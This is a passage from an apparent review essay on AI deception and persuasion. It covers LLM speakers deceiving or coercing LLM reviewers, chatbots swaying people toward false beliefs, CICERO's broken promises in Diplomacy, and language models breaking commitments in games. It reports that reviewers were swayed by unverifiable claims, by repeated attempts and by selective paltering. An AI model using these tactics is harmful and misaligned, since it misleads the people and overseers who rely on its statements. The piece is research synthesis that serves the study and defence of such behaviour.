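A baseline run ended with the reviewer's first decision. Speakers told to influence the reviewer could answer a rejection and try again, up to three times. Deception had raised approvals by only 5 points at the reviewer's first reply. The increase grew to 16 points by the fourth turn, 25 by the sixth and 31 by the eighth.

No honest speaker could repeat the same request three more times, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of lying from that of repetition. The coercion runs provide a rough check because speakers there had the same extra chances. In the data-protection review, they gained nothing while deceivers gained 37 points, so repetition alone probably explains little of the deceivers' gain there, unless the threats also made reviewers more stubborn. The 31 points are best read as the combined effect of letting a speaker lie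 and letting it keep trying. Making the first decision final might remove much of that effect, though speakers that knew about the rule would probably make their strongest claims first.

The persuaders were told not to make anything up, but 57% of their runs contained a false claim, ranging from 13% for GPT-5.4 to 81% for Grok 4.20. Reviewers approved about 30% of the runs with a false claim and 24% of those without. The 19-point rise is therefore the effect of asking a model to persuade, including any lies it told. Honest argument still seems to have worked, since the 18-point estimate excludes every run in which the researchers detected a lie, though it uses only 37% of the persuasion runs.

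The models may also have recognized that they were being tested, which Smith and colleagues did not control for. A speaker that suspects a test might lie less because of its safety training, or more because nothing real is at stake, so the effect in real use could be larger or smaller. In these three settings, the speakers had a separate reasoning step but the reviewers did not. The results therefore apply best to reviewers that answer without reasoning first, and reviewers that do reason first might catch more lies.

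All of these figures measure what speakers can do when told to, not how often models would coerce or deceive other AIs unprompted. The forum post *Coercion and Deception in AI-to-AI Management* introduces *Manager Coercion Bench*, which tests for this unprompted behavior by putting a model in charge of AI subordinates in an ordinary office.

### False facts, and claims that nobody could check

In about 60% of the approvals that followed persuasion or deception, the reviewer had changed its rating of how serious a fault was. The researchers checked whether false claims caused these changes. They counted a claim as false if the documents contradicted it, or if it reported an event that the documents would have recorded but did not. A language model labeled the claims, and human raters agreed with 85% of the "false" labels they checked.

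Among speakers told to deceive, false claims went with far more approvals in one setting than in the others.

| Setting | Approved with a false claim | Approved without one |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 48% | 16% |
| Code | 48% | 44% |
| Research method | 19% | 14% |

The speakers chose when to lie, so the gaps partly reflect which models were lying. Nearly half of the deception runs without a false claim came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which seldom won approval whether it lied or not. Four of the speakers had enough runs of both kinds to compare. Across the three settings, approvals were 6 to 13 points higher when one of these speakers lied, compared with 16 points for all speakers together.

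Comparing the agents by their instructions is fairer, because the researchers assigned those. In the data-protection review, the instruction to deceive raised approvals by 37 points and the instruction to persuade raised them by 16. In code review, the rises were 31 and 27. The gap between the two instructions was therefore about 21 points in the data-protection review and 4 in code review, which fits the pattern in the table.

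In the deception condition, code reviewers approved faulty programs 393 times without hearing any claim that was counted as false. Smith and colleagues read 30 of these approvals. In 24 of them, the reviewer had lowered its rating of the flaw at least partly because of a statement about how the company would run the software, for example that another program would later correct the rounding errors. No document covered these matters and the speaker had no way of knowing about them, but reviewers repeated the statements as facts. The statements were not counted as false because nothing contradicted them. Speakers admitted afterwards to inventing such a statement only once.

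The sample is small, and the paper gives no similar count for persuaders, whose approvals in code review rose almost as much. Still, the count points to a weakness that access to documents does not fix. The security test could prove that a flaw existed, but how much the flaw mattered depended on facts outside the file, and the reviewer had only the speaker's word for those.

Statements of this kind are cheap talk from a speaker that always wants the same answer, so they should not have swayed a rational reviewer, but the reviewers were credulous. Credulity may be reasonable where most submitters are honest, though the rare liar can exploit it. Practitioners whom Smith and colleagues consulted about the data-protection setting said that people who submit a faulty proposal usually think it complies or see it as a grey area.

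The three reviewer models had different weaknesses. This table shows how many points the instruction to deceive added to each reviewer's approvals, averaged over the six speakers.

| Reviewer | Data protection | Code | Research method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −2 | +30 | +12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +53 | +41 | +20 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +60 | +23 | +10 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved slightly fewer data-protection requests from deceivers than from baseline speakers. It rejected one request, saying that an "unverifiable, in-conversation fabrication" could not replace the official record. But its approval rate for faulty programs was 30 points higher with deceivers. The other two models often accepted claims that the record did not support. For instance, Gemma 4 31B approved a feature partly because a procedure for handling objections "is now documented", although the speaker was the only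 source for this.

The settings also differed in how much leeway the reviewer had. The data-protection reviewer had instructions to interpret the rules reasonably and to treat a gap as less serious if the context strongly implied that a safeguard existed, while the code reviewer had stricter instructions. Some of the contrast between settings may come from how the instructions were worded, though this cannot explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse under the stricter rules.

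A reviewer may rely on a claim even when it is labeled as unverified. *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) tests reviewers that handle requests in retail and insurance claims, university administration and banking. Each reviewer receives written criteria, a sheet of verified facts and a note from the customer explicitly marked as unverified. The reviewer is told to apply the criteria to the verified facts, so an approval that rests on the note breaks the rules. The paper reports that reviewers can still favor unverified claims that arrive in a separate message. As in the code reviews, such a claim can fill a gap in the record without contradicting it.

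### A private calendar and a shared forum

Smith and colleagues also tested agents with no authority over each other. In the scheduling setting, two assistants arrange a meeting for their employers. Each sees only its own employer's calendar, and one side's preferred time always clashes with something on the other's calendar. One slot suits both well enough, and about 97% of baseline runs ended in such a compromise.

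An assistant instructed to deceive got its preferred meeting time in 70% of runs, compared with 3% in the baseline. An assistant using persuasion got its preferred time in 36% of runs, but another 35% ended with no meeting because the persuader would not accept a compromise. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant listener, gave up its own side's interests in 1% of persuasion runs and 53% of deception runs. It had a reasoning step, which the reviewers had lacked. The listener could not see the other calendar, so it could not check the speaker's claims about other commitments.

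The shared-research setting tested only persuasion. Two agents worked on methods for training AI models and posted their findings to a common forum. One had a hidden instruction to draw the other away from its line of research. With this instruction, the share of runs in which the other agent changed direction rose by 21 percentage points, according to a grader model that read its work. The effect depended heavily on which model had the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the share by 62 points against a copy of itself, while GPT-5.4 mini had no clear effect on any model. The instructed agents rarely made anything up, so checking each post for false statements would have caught few of these attempts.

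### Threats that reviewers set aside

Besides talking, the coercing speakers could file damaging reports on the reviewer or put a named employee's career at risk within the simulation, and the reviewer received an alert when they did. The threats still had little effect. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the threat in 80% of cases and said in 77% that it did not affect their decision. When they approved a request, they sometimes mentioned the threats but never gave them as a reason.

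The approval rates offer little support for the possibility, raised by Smith and colleagues, that reviewers gave in to threats but cited the speaker's arguments as their reason. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly ever threatened a reviewer and won approval in 18% of its coercion runs. Kimi K2.6 threatened in 98% of its runs and also won approval in 18%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro threatened in all of its runs and won approval in 13%. False claims appeared in 42% of coercion runs, so part of the small overall rise in approvals may come from lies. A reviewer's resistance to threats is therefore poor evidence that it will resist deception.

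### Requiring a source for every claim

One remedy is for the reviewer to accept a claim only if it can trace the claim to a record. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system in which an agent that proposes a claim must say what kind of evidence supports it and exactly where that evidence is. A separate verifier retrieves the cited content from the original source. If the claim is exact, such as a stored number, the verifier mechanically compares it with the cited content. If the claim needs interpretation, a model that sees only the claim and the cited content decides whether they match. The system rejects any claim whose source the verifier cannot retrieve, and it records the rejection.

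In the code reviews, a rule like this would have excluded the statements about how the company would run the software and caught the objection procedure that existed only in the speaker's message. Repeated attempts should also be less useful if the model that checks the claim is not given the conversation.

The rule would burden honest submitters, who would have to document facts that reviewers now take on trust. Reviewers would reject some true claims because nobody had written them down. The rule also doesn't address arguments over how serious a documented fault is, because a submitter can make them without false or unsupported facts. A second speaker assigned to argue for rejection might answer those arguments, as in debates before a judge.

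## Chatbots persuading people of true and false claims

The reviewers that approved faulty requests were language models, but researchers have also tested how far chatbots can persuade people, in randomized trials with more than 100,000 participants in total. These trials measure three different outcomes. A person can change an attitude, such as support for a housing policy, without believing anything false. They can come to believe something false, such as that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behavior. They can also act, by signing a petition or giving money, without changing their mind much. Only causing a false belief counts as deception here, though false claims can also help to change attitudes and actions.

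### Attitudes on political issues

The largest trials measured attitudes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models, from tiny open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The model was told to argue for one side of a political issue, and the study covered 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which averaged nine minutes.

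Participants in the average condition moved 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved participants 11.8 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial change.

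Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point. Telling it to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. The project covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Policy conversations in the first experiment had a median length of 14 minutes. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win £1,000. Some later practiced against the AI that had beaten them. The table shows the shift each group produced, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how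 many points further the AI moved people.

| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best crowd workers from a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

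People seem harder to persuade about candidates than about issues. In Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the chatbots had little effect on people who already supported the chatbot's candidate and moved opposing voters by up to about four points out of 100.

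### Why persuasive models made more false claims

In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. Accuracy usually fell when persuasion rose. With the prompt to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o went from fewer than 10 checkable claims per conversation to more than 25, but the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, while its accurate share was 12.5 points lower. For the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, the researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

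This doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade better than facts. A model that makes more claims may run out of accurate ones. When the researchers told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that, across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

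The 2026 follow-up found the same pattern. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Holding the AI to human message length and speed cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, but because length and speed changed too, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the claims. Participants were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims they heard had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. So a speaker gains little by lying more, though being careless with facts also does it almost no harm.

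### False beliefs, and whether truth has an advantage

Most political attitudes are neither true nor false, so these trials cannot show how often people end up deceived. That requires claims known to be true or false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Fact checks rated 91% of the theories as false. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued either for or against the theory. The table shows the change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

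| Model | Arguing for | Arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the models were free to lie, they were not consistently better at changing average belief when arguing for the truth. GPT-4o was about equally effective on each side, Claude did better arguing for conspiracies, and Gemini did better arguing against them. Large changes of mind were more common when the model argued for the truth. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Average belief among those who heard the case for the theory rose from about 54 to 68, so many of them probably became more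 open to it without being convinced.

Making more false claims did not obviously make a chatbot more persuasive. When arguing for conspiracy theories, Gemini made false claims 89% of the time and Claude 41% of the time, yet Claude changed people's beliefs more. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Telling the model to use only accurate claims cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy by about two thirds and left the effect of arguing against one nearly unchanged. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model gave up its assigned side. In the rest, it still raised belief in the conspiracy by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. This is paltering, like the forklift seller's remark about the mechanic, and checking claims one at a time would miss much of it. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored the instruction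 to promote conspiracies and argued against them. The people it was told to persuade ended up 14 points less convinced of the theory.

Truth had a clearer advantage in a quiz that paid people for correct answers. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues' *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), 888 people answered ten two-option questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

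People working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Accuracy was 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, who earned money for success, the figures were 78.0% and 62.4%. Claude's deceptive advice changed accuracy by more percentage points than its honest advice did, but people working alone had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Compared with people working alone, honest advice from Claude cut errors by about 41%, while deceptive advice cut correct answers by about 22%. By that measure, honest advice was nearly twice as effective.

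The 15-point drop is the closest measure in these trials of how many false answers people came to believe, but someone who was guessing may have switched answers without believing the new one. The results probably differ from those of the conspiracy study because quiz takers often knew the answer beforehand, while participants in the conspiracy study had picked topics they were unsure about.

Chatbots can also reduce false beliefs when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run within days of the 2024 shooting of Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of activist Charlie Kirk. The experiments involved 472 and 1,042 people who held conspiratorial views about these events. Talking with the chatbot about them lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a chat about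 something else, and by about 6 compared with a list of known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking people what would change their minds.

### Actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to talk with a model about one of eight real petitions and measured how many signed. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

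The models and prompts that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few conditions, and with signing varying little among the strategies in the second experiment, the experiments could have missed a real link. It is more informative that attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who did. Getting sympathizers to sign requires no false belief and little change of attitude.

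The comparison with canvassers also measured real donations. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence.

Chatbots' effect on what people do varies with the subject. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The comparison group read cards slanted the same way. On public policy, chatting with the model made people more willing to sign a petition but had no significant effect on donations. On investments, it affected whether people staked a bonus on their chosen strategy but not whether they asked to see an adviser. On food supplements, it changed beliefs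 but did not affect either of the actions tested. Participants thought the choices were real, though the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

Akbulut and colleagues also told the model to use tactics such as guilt and fear in some conversations. In the policy conversations, it used these tactics in 30% of its replies, compared with 9% when it had a hidden goal but no such instruction. The instruction made no significant difference to people's beliefs or actions on policy. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a trial in one country may be a poor guide to another.

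In the conspiracy study, participants wrote mock social media posts and said how likely they would be to share them, which is weaker evidence than actual sharing. When a chatbot argued against a theory, the share who would post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points. When a chatbot argued for one, that share rose by at most 9 points, and the increase was not statistically significant for any of the models. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect.

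### What limited the effect

Knowing about the subject helped only modestly. In the comparison with human persuaders, the AI's lead fell from 7.0 to 5.4 points as people knew more about the issue. In the conspiracy study, people with more education were slightly harder to move in either direction.

A short warning reduced persuasion much more. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Attitudes moved about 8 points without the warning, and the warning cut that change by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference, perhaps because its side soon became obvious. The warning did not noticeably lower trust in AI in general.

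Suspicion can also make people resist the truth. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. A message suggesting that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party made its corrections 28% less effective. The share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. Warned participants also wrote more and argued back more. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning also weakens accurate corrections, which listeners would most need to know before relying on it.

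People may also discount a slant they have learned to expect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied chatbots that flatter users and favor what they already want to do. They gave each of 1,500 people ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share. Participants stated their leaning, then either chatted with an AI or went straight to the decision. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Most of the 249 surveyed researchers expected the chats to push participants with opposite leanings further apart, but those participants' choices ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together.

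When the researchers made the AI even more flattering, choices converged less, but they still ended up no further apart than without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users subtract the slant they are used to, much as the warehouse could subtract 12 points from the contractor's figure, and are influenced only by slant beyond that. People who used AI at least weekly converged more, which fits this explanation. The evidence is indirect, because useful facts in the conversation could also bring choices together even if users subtracted nothing.

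Quiz takers seem to have learned within minutes to give Claude's advice less weight. Their agreement with its wrong answers fell by 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their agreement with its right answers did not fall significantly. After Claude argued for a wrong answer and they stayed confident in the right one, they followed its advice 60% of the time, down from 73%. They showed no such drop with human persuaders.

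Fact checks helped people who had already come to believe a false claim. At the end of the conspiracy study, participants had a second conversation in which they learned that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. In the group that had talked with the model without safeguards, belief fell 19 points, ending 6 points below its level before the first conversation. Some of this drop may have come from learning about the deception rather than from the rebuttals. The correction also came right away, whereas outside the laboratory a false belief might last for months before anyone challenged it.

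Attitude changes faded considerably. Five to ten months after the debates with human and AI persuaders, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. When participants were asked to donate again, about four and a half months after the first request, there was no remaining effect of either. The experiments on new conspiracy theories instead tested whether a conversation about one event made people more skeptical about the next. Two months after the conversations about the Trump shooting, participants were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. The conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church.

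### Would the effects be smaller or larger outside a survey?

Paid trials may overstate real effects because few people would choose to spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot, and those who join a study may be unusually open to it. Outside a survey, people also hear from the other side, and politicians attack chatbots as biased, which DiGiuseppe and Robison found makes the chatbots less persuasive. Campaigns may also have cheaper options. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that a conversation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than watching a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds.

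The trials may understate real effects because they test a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot whose purpose may be obvious. Nature Asia pointed out that participants in the US election study knew the AI would try to persuade them. If a general warning halves the effect, a chatbot that hides its purpose could be more persuasive. Many people also talk with the same chatbot every week, and nobody has shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. In the conspiracy study, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, but frequent users were harder to persuade, so regular use could strengthen or weaken the effect. Trials that measure only attitudes also miss whether a chatbot can prompt people to act on views they already hold.

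Both cases can be right, because the first is mostly about how many people would have such a conversation and the second is about how it would affect them. Suppose one voter in twenty had a conversation like those in the 2025 trials a month before an election, all with chatbots backing the same side. If each conversation shifted the voter's opinion by 9.4 points and about 40% of that shift lasted a month, average opinion among all voters would move by about 0.2 points. If half of voters had such a conversation, it would move by about 1.9 points.

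## Promises that agents can break: Diplomacy and simpler games

A promise is easier to check than a false claim about a policy or a conspiracy. The listener may never learn that the claim was false, but usually sees whether the speaker keeps the promise. Still, a speaker can break a promise that was sincere when made, and by then the listener may have acted on it. The listener's main protection is that the speaker may want to be believed next time.

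### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose agents at two warehouses promise each other, every week, to lend a forklift on the other's busy day. If both keep their promises, each gets 3. If both break them, each gets 1. If only one breaks its promise, that agent borrows without lending and gets 5, while the other gets 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, each agent does better that week by breaking its promise, whatever the other does.

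If the warehouses deal only once, the promise is worthless. Now suppose that after each week there is a probability δ that they deal again, and that each agent answers a broken promise by never lending again. Keeping the promise earns 3 a week for as long as the dealings last. Breaking it earns 5 now and 1 in every later week. Keeping it pays if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), and therefore δ ≥ 1/2

An agent that betrays gains 2 once and loses 2 in each later week, and the expected number of later weeks is δ/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, the agent can expect nine more weeks, so it gives up 18 to gain 2. If δ is 0.3, it gives up only about 0.86, so betrayal leaves it better off.

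Even when δ is high, trust is only one possible equilibrium. If each agent expects the other to break its word, both do so every week, and neither would gain by being the only one to keep it. Trust also depends on the agents not knowing which week is the last. If both know that it is week 10, neither has a reason to keep its promise then. Since both will break their promises in week 10 whatever happens in week 9, neither has a reason to keep its promise in week 9 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. *SODE* (2026), a study of groups of language models, notes that in practice cooperation often collapses near the end.

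### CICERO and the dispute over its honesty

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power in 1901, compete for territory. They negotiate in private, then write down their moves and carry them out simultaneously. Players need each other's help to advance, but no agreement is binding.

In November 2022, Meta AI announced CICERO, an AI system that plays Diplomacy in ordinary English (Meta AI, 2022). CICERO inferred the other players' intentions partly from their messages and planned its own moves. A language model then wrote messages that were supposed to reflect those plans, such as sending a French fleet to Portugal. Meta's paper, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), reports that CICERO scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an anonymous online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than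 one game. According to Meta AI, it sent about 130 messages per game and faced 82 people in all.

Meta's researchers said they had trained CICERO to be "largely honest and helpful" and that it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disputed these claims in an earlier survey, also called *AI Deception*, after comparing them with game transcripts. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised to defend England there, and then told Germany they could attack. In another, it attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When a player asked where it had been during a ten-minute outage, CICERO said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

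Park and colleagues point out that an honest commitment requires the speaker to mean it and then keep it. Basing messages on planned moves helps only with the first requirement, because a message that matches the plan becomes false if the plan later changes. A change of plan doesn't easily explain the North Sea case, because CICERO made its promise to England after agreeing to attack. The method could not have prevented the girlfriend remark, which had nothing to do with moves. The transcripts show that CICERO deceived people, but a few selected examples cannot show how often.

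### The study of 24 games

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured broken commitments and persuasion in 24 new games between people and copies of CICERO, which produced 27,665 messages. Before each round of negotiation, people entered the moves they were planning, and the researchers took CICERO's plans from its logs. A program then extracted proposed moves from the messages. The researchers counted a broken commitment when a player agreed to a move but did not make it, and successful persuasion when a player made a suggested move that was not in its original plan.

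| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to CICERO | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| CICERO to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 0.6% | 7.0% |

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, although it broke fewer commitments than human players did and was about half as good as they were at persuading people. It seems to have won through its choice of moves. In another 180 games, copies of CICERO played only each other, some with messages and some without. Playing France rather than Russia added 2.8 supply centers, the territories that decide the game, while the best form of communication added 0.2, which could be due to chance. No people took part in those games, so the results don't measure how much CICERO's messages helped it against people.

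The rates of broken commitments are rough estimates. Only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and it missed about three in ten real cases. It also could not detect a betrayed alliance unless someone had named a specific move. The comparison between people and CICERO holds only if the program made similar errors for both.

People nevertheless marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. They knew a bot was playing and usually identified it, which may be why they distrusted it. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, offers another explanation in a university article, *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024). He says CICERO repeated things that Diplomacy players tend to say, and its messages did not reflect what it was doing. CICERO could still have broken few commitments if most of the mismatched messages contained no specific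 promise.

People were poor judges of lies. By their own count they told each other 45 lies, and the recipients marked 162 messages as lies but caught only five of the 45. People lied more often to CICERO, in about 5.3% of their messages to it compared with 2.0% of their messages to each other. (The paper gives 3.7% and 0.6% because it divides both counts by all the messages people sent.) Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players thought CICERO did not hold grudges. If so, they were responding to the same incentive as in the forklift example, where the only reason not to betray a partner is the threat of losing their cooperation.

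General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment where a model played Turkey while every other power considered it an enemy, and had to improve relations using an assigned method of persuasion. Lies and sincere apologies worked markedly more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Mistral-Small, a small model, played all the other powers, so stronger models might respond differently.

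### Promises in games played once

In simpler games, researchers can calculate whether an agent gains by breaking a promise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested nine language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six standard games with groups of three to five. The games involve splitting a restaurant bill, going to a bar that is fun only when it is not crowded, fishing in a lake that can collapse, paying into a shared fund, volunteering for an unpleasant job, and working on a project whose reward depends on whoever tries least. The prompt listed what the model and the others had publicly announced, and the model then chose its real action in private. Each game was played once, so nobody could retaliate.

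The models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rates for each model are averages of the paper's figures and assume that everyone else kept their promises.

| Effect of breaking the promise | Share of all scenarios |
|---|---|
| The model gained and the group was no worse off | 29% |
| The model gained and the group was worse off | 16% |
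| The model did not gain but the group did | 3% |
| Neither gained | 8% |

About four in five broken promises would have benefited the player who broke them. But if other players break their promises as often as these models did, many of the gains disappear. In the volunteering game, when three players have all promised to volunteer, one can back out and gain 1 without harming anyone. If all three back out, each loses 5.

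The overall rate also depends heavily on the promises that the experimenters assigned. In the shared-fund game, players announce a contribution of 0 to 5 tokens, and contributing nothing always earns the most. A model that ignores its promise and keeps all its tokens will break five of the six possible promises, or 83%. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke exactly that share. The experiment shows that an assigned promise barely restrains many models when they gain by breaking it, but it cannot show how often they would choose to make a false promise.

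Most models usually explained their action without acknowledging that it broke a promise. This looks more like choosing the option with the highest payoff than planning to deceive, although the written reasoning may omit part of what produced the choice.

### Promises that models choose themselves

Much of the same team let models make their own promises in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Each agent then saw what the others had done and rated how much it trusted them.

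Across the games, the share of broken promises ranged from 0% to 98.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 broke no promises in the project game but broke 62% in the volunteering game. In the cases with the most broken promises, the agent's private plan usually already described the mismatch between its promise and what it intended to do, so the agent probably didn't change its mind late.

Broken promises did not always do harm, so counting them does not show whether anyone was hurt. In the restaurant game, everyone is better off if everyone orders the cheap dish, but each diner gains by ordering the expensive one. Groups of GPT-5.2 broke 97% of their promises by ordering the expensive dish, and earned 2 points each. Groups of Llama 4 Maverick broke 98% by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, and earned almost 3 points each.

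Some models became more honest with experience. In the shared-fund game, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke nearly every promise in the first round but fewer than one in ten by the end. They may have learned to protect their credibility. The drop does not prove that they cooperated more, because an agent that says it will contribute nothing, and then contributes nothing, is also honest. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 became less honest, and its rate of broken promises rose from 10% to more than 33%.

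### Many empty threats, few betrayals

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studied promises among agents that compete but depend on a shared resource. Twenty copies of GPT-5-mini built up industry and weapons and could attack their neighbors. Both activities could use up a common stock called the biosphere, and if it ran out, everyone lost. The researchers falsely told the agents that green production could restore the biosphere. In most runs, each agent declared whom it would attack next turn, if anyone.

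Without permission to lie, 44% of the declarations did not match what the agent did next, compared with 65% with permission. Most mismatches were bluffs, in which the agent threatened an attack and did not carry it out, or diversions, in which it attacked someone other than the named target. Permission to lie doubled diversions from 17% to 34% of declarations. Backstabs, in which an agent promised peace and then attacked, made up only 0.4% to 2%.

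The backstab rate may understate betrayal because it is a share of all declarations, including threats, rather than of promises of peace alone. The experiment may also overstate lying. It had no record of private plans like the one in *When Agents Lie*, so some of the bluffs and diversions it counted may have been honest intentions that the agent dropped when conditions changed.

With the declarations, 7% of runs ended in extinction, compared with 40% without them, but the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%, and attacks rose slightly. When agents were given a record of how truthful each neighbor had been, they lied about as often overall, but backstabs were rarer. The record also preserved 14 to 15 percentage points more of the biosphere.

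Telling agents how much of the biosphere remained did not make them more honest either. They still lied in 65% to 70% of declarations, with more bluffs and fewer diversions. When the biosphere started large, disclosure reduced the share left at the end from 73% to 57%, perhaps because agents saw that there was plenty. This drop appears in the paper's detailed results, although its abstract states the opposite. When the biosphere started small, disclosure reduced attacks from 284 to 223 per run, but every run still ended in extinction.

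### Free messages and steadier play

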